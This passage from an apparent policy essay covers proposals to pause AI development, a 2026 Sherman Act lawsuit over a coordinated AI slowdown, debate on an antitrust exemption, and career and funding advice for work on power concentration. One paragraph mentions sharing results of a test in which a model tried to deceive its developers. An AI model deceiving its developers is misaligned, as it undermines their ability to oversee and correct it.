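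Pausing AI development could entrench today's leaders too. Barak compares a pause to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which confirmed the special position of the countries that had already tested nuclear weapons. The effect depends on what companies stop doing. If they stop training larger models but keep selling existing ones, they may compete even harder for customers before the pause ends, whereas everyone else falls further behind if companies keep using new models themselves without releasing them. Barak was pleasantly surprised that one detailed plan for a pause, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040 Plan A*, included openness about research and wide access to AI.

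### The lawsuit over a slowdown

This conflict reached an American court in September 2026. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate on slowing down so that safety measures could keep up. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day, Huamani reported. Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*.

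The subscribers say the companies broke section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. They argue that rivals who agree to improve their products more slowly give customers less for their money. They want an injunction and triple damages, and hope to represent paying subscribers across the country.

The subscribers' evidence is unusual because almost all of it is public. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, found no leaked emails or confidential witnesses in the complaint. Amodei had written that the government would need to grant a narrow waiver for some safety discussions. Altman then said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption, and a colleague confirmed that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The subscribers use Amodei's request as evidence that the companies knew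 they were taking a legal risk, and Altman's reply as evidence that they went ahead anyway.

The subscribers don't claim that the companies' safety concerns are fake, and they don't object to a company slowing down by itself. Their lawyer says AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies control its safety. This is an argument about concentrated power, because four companies that can jointly decide how fast the technology advances have made a decision that affects everyone, and voters had no say in it.

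A company that slows down alone may lose its customers to competitors. In July, senior employees of several leading AI companies signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, and asked the government to support a global effort. If they are right, a rule that lets companies hold back only individually may produce very little restraint.

Officials have shown little sympathy for AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption. Senator Josh Hawley said "there is no world" in which he would agree to exempt such powerful companies. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, questioned whether companies that ask for both regulation and an exemption are sincere (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The Trump administration dismissed the request as an attempt to keep out competitors (Law360, *Trump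 Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). But some senators tried to add an exemption to a defense bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

Critics of corporate power are suspicious too. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse but still propose a structure for safety talks.

A compromise may be possible. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the competition experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but saw value in official guidance. Companies can already describe a plan to the Department of Justice and ask whether it would object, and several experts thought this procedure would suit safety agreements. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also argues that AI companies have more room to work together than the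 debate over an exemption suggests.

One expert warned that industries have often used safety as cover for standards that hurt competitors. Another doubted that the law lets courts weigh safety against lost competition, and cited a 1978 Supreme Court decision. A society of engineers had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would be dangerous, and the court rejected that argument.

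The effect of an agreement between AI companies depends more on its terms than on its label. Sharing the results of a test in which a model tried to deceive its developers would make everyone safer and leave the companies free to compete. Agreeing to train new models more slowly would give smaller rivals a chance to catch up, as long as the same limit didn't bind them. Agreeing only to delay releases would be worst for the distribution of power. If companies now use a new model for three months before selling it, and agree to wait nine months instead, the public's AI will be six months further behind theirs.

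A government regulator could set the pace instead, which would at least make somebody accountable to voters. But it would also give officials more power over the most important technology in the country. A court or legislature would reduce that danger if it could inspect the regulator's decisions with the help of capable AI.

### An engineer, an economist and a funder

A machine-learning engineer is probably most useful on work that helps both to align AI and to limit the concentration of power, such as audits for hidden loyalties, security or law-following AI. This work needs the same skills as alignment research, and the engineer can take it up without first deciding whether executives or AI systems are the greater danger. But someone who is unusually good at core alignment research and expects superintelligence within two years should probably stay with that research. An engineer inside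 a leading AI company may also be able to do more by arguing for independent approval of changes to its models than an outsider could with a year of research.

An economist would often need years of retraining to be useful in technical alignment, so their choice is mostly between different kinds of work on power and income. Many papers already argue that the rich should pay more tax, but far fewer people have worked out how a government could stay answerable to its citizens when most of its revenue comes from a few AI companies. Longview lists this question among its priorities, along with how to keep AI secure without nationalising it, since a government might respond to a sudden economic shock by taking over AI development. A competition economist could also help regulators tell a useful safety agreement from a cartel.

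80,000 Hours gives similar but more general advice. It doesn't yet recommend direct work on concentrated power to most people, but it thinks such work is "pretty likely" to be the best option for someone well placed to help, who might be a researcher, a constitutional lawyer or a former defence official.

A funder can support work on more than one problem, and can enlarge a field by more than a single recruit can. At $200,000 a person, $8 million a year would double a field of 40 people but add less than 7% to a field of 600. Finding 40 people worth hiring would be harder than paying them. Few candidates have any experience of the subject, and a careless project could do harm, so it makes sense to start with retraining grants and short projects and expand the ones that work.

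Funders should also look for useful work that nobody else has a reason to pay for. AI companies will pay for some alignment research because customers don't want unreliable products, and for security because they don't want rivals to steal their models. They have little reason to build a tool that helps a legislative committee investigate their own contracts with the army. A donor who thinks takeover is the larger risk might still fund such a tool, because it would cost millions of dollars, a small part of what alignment already receives.
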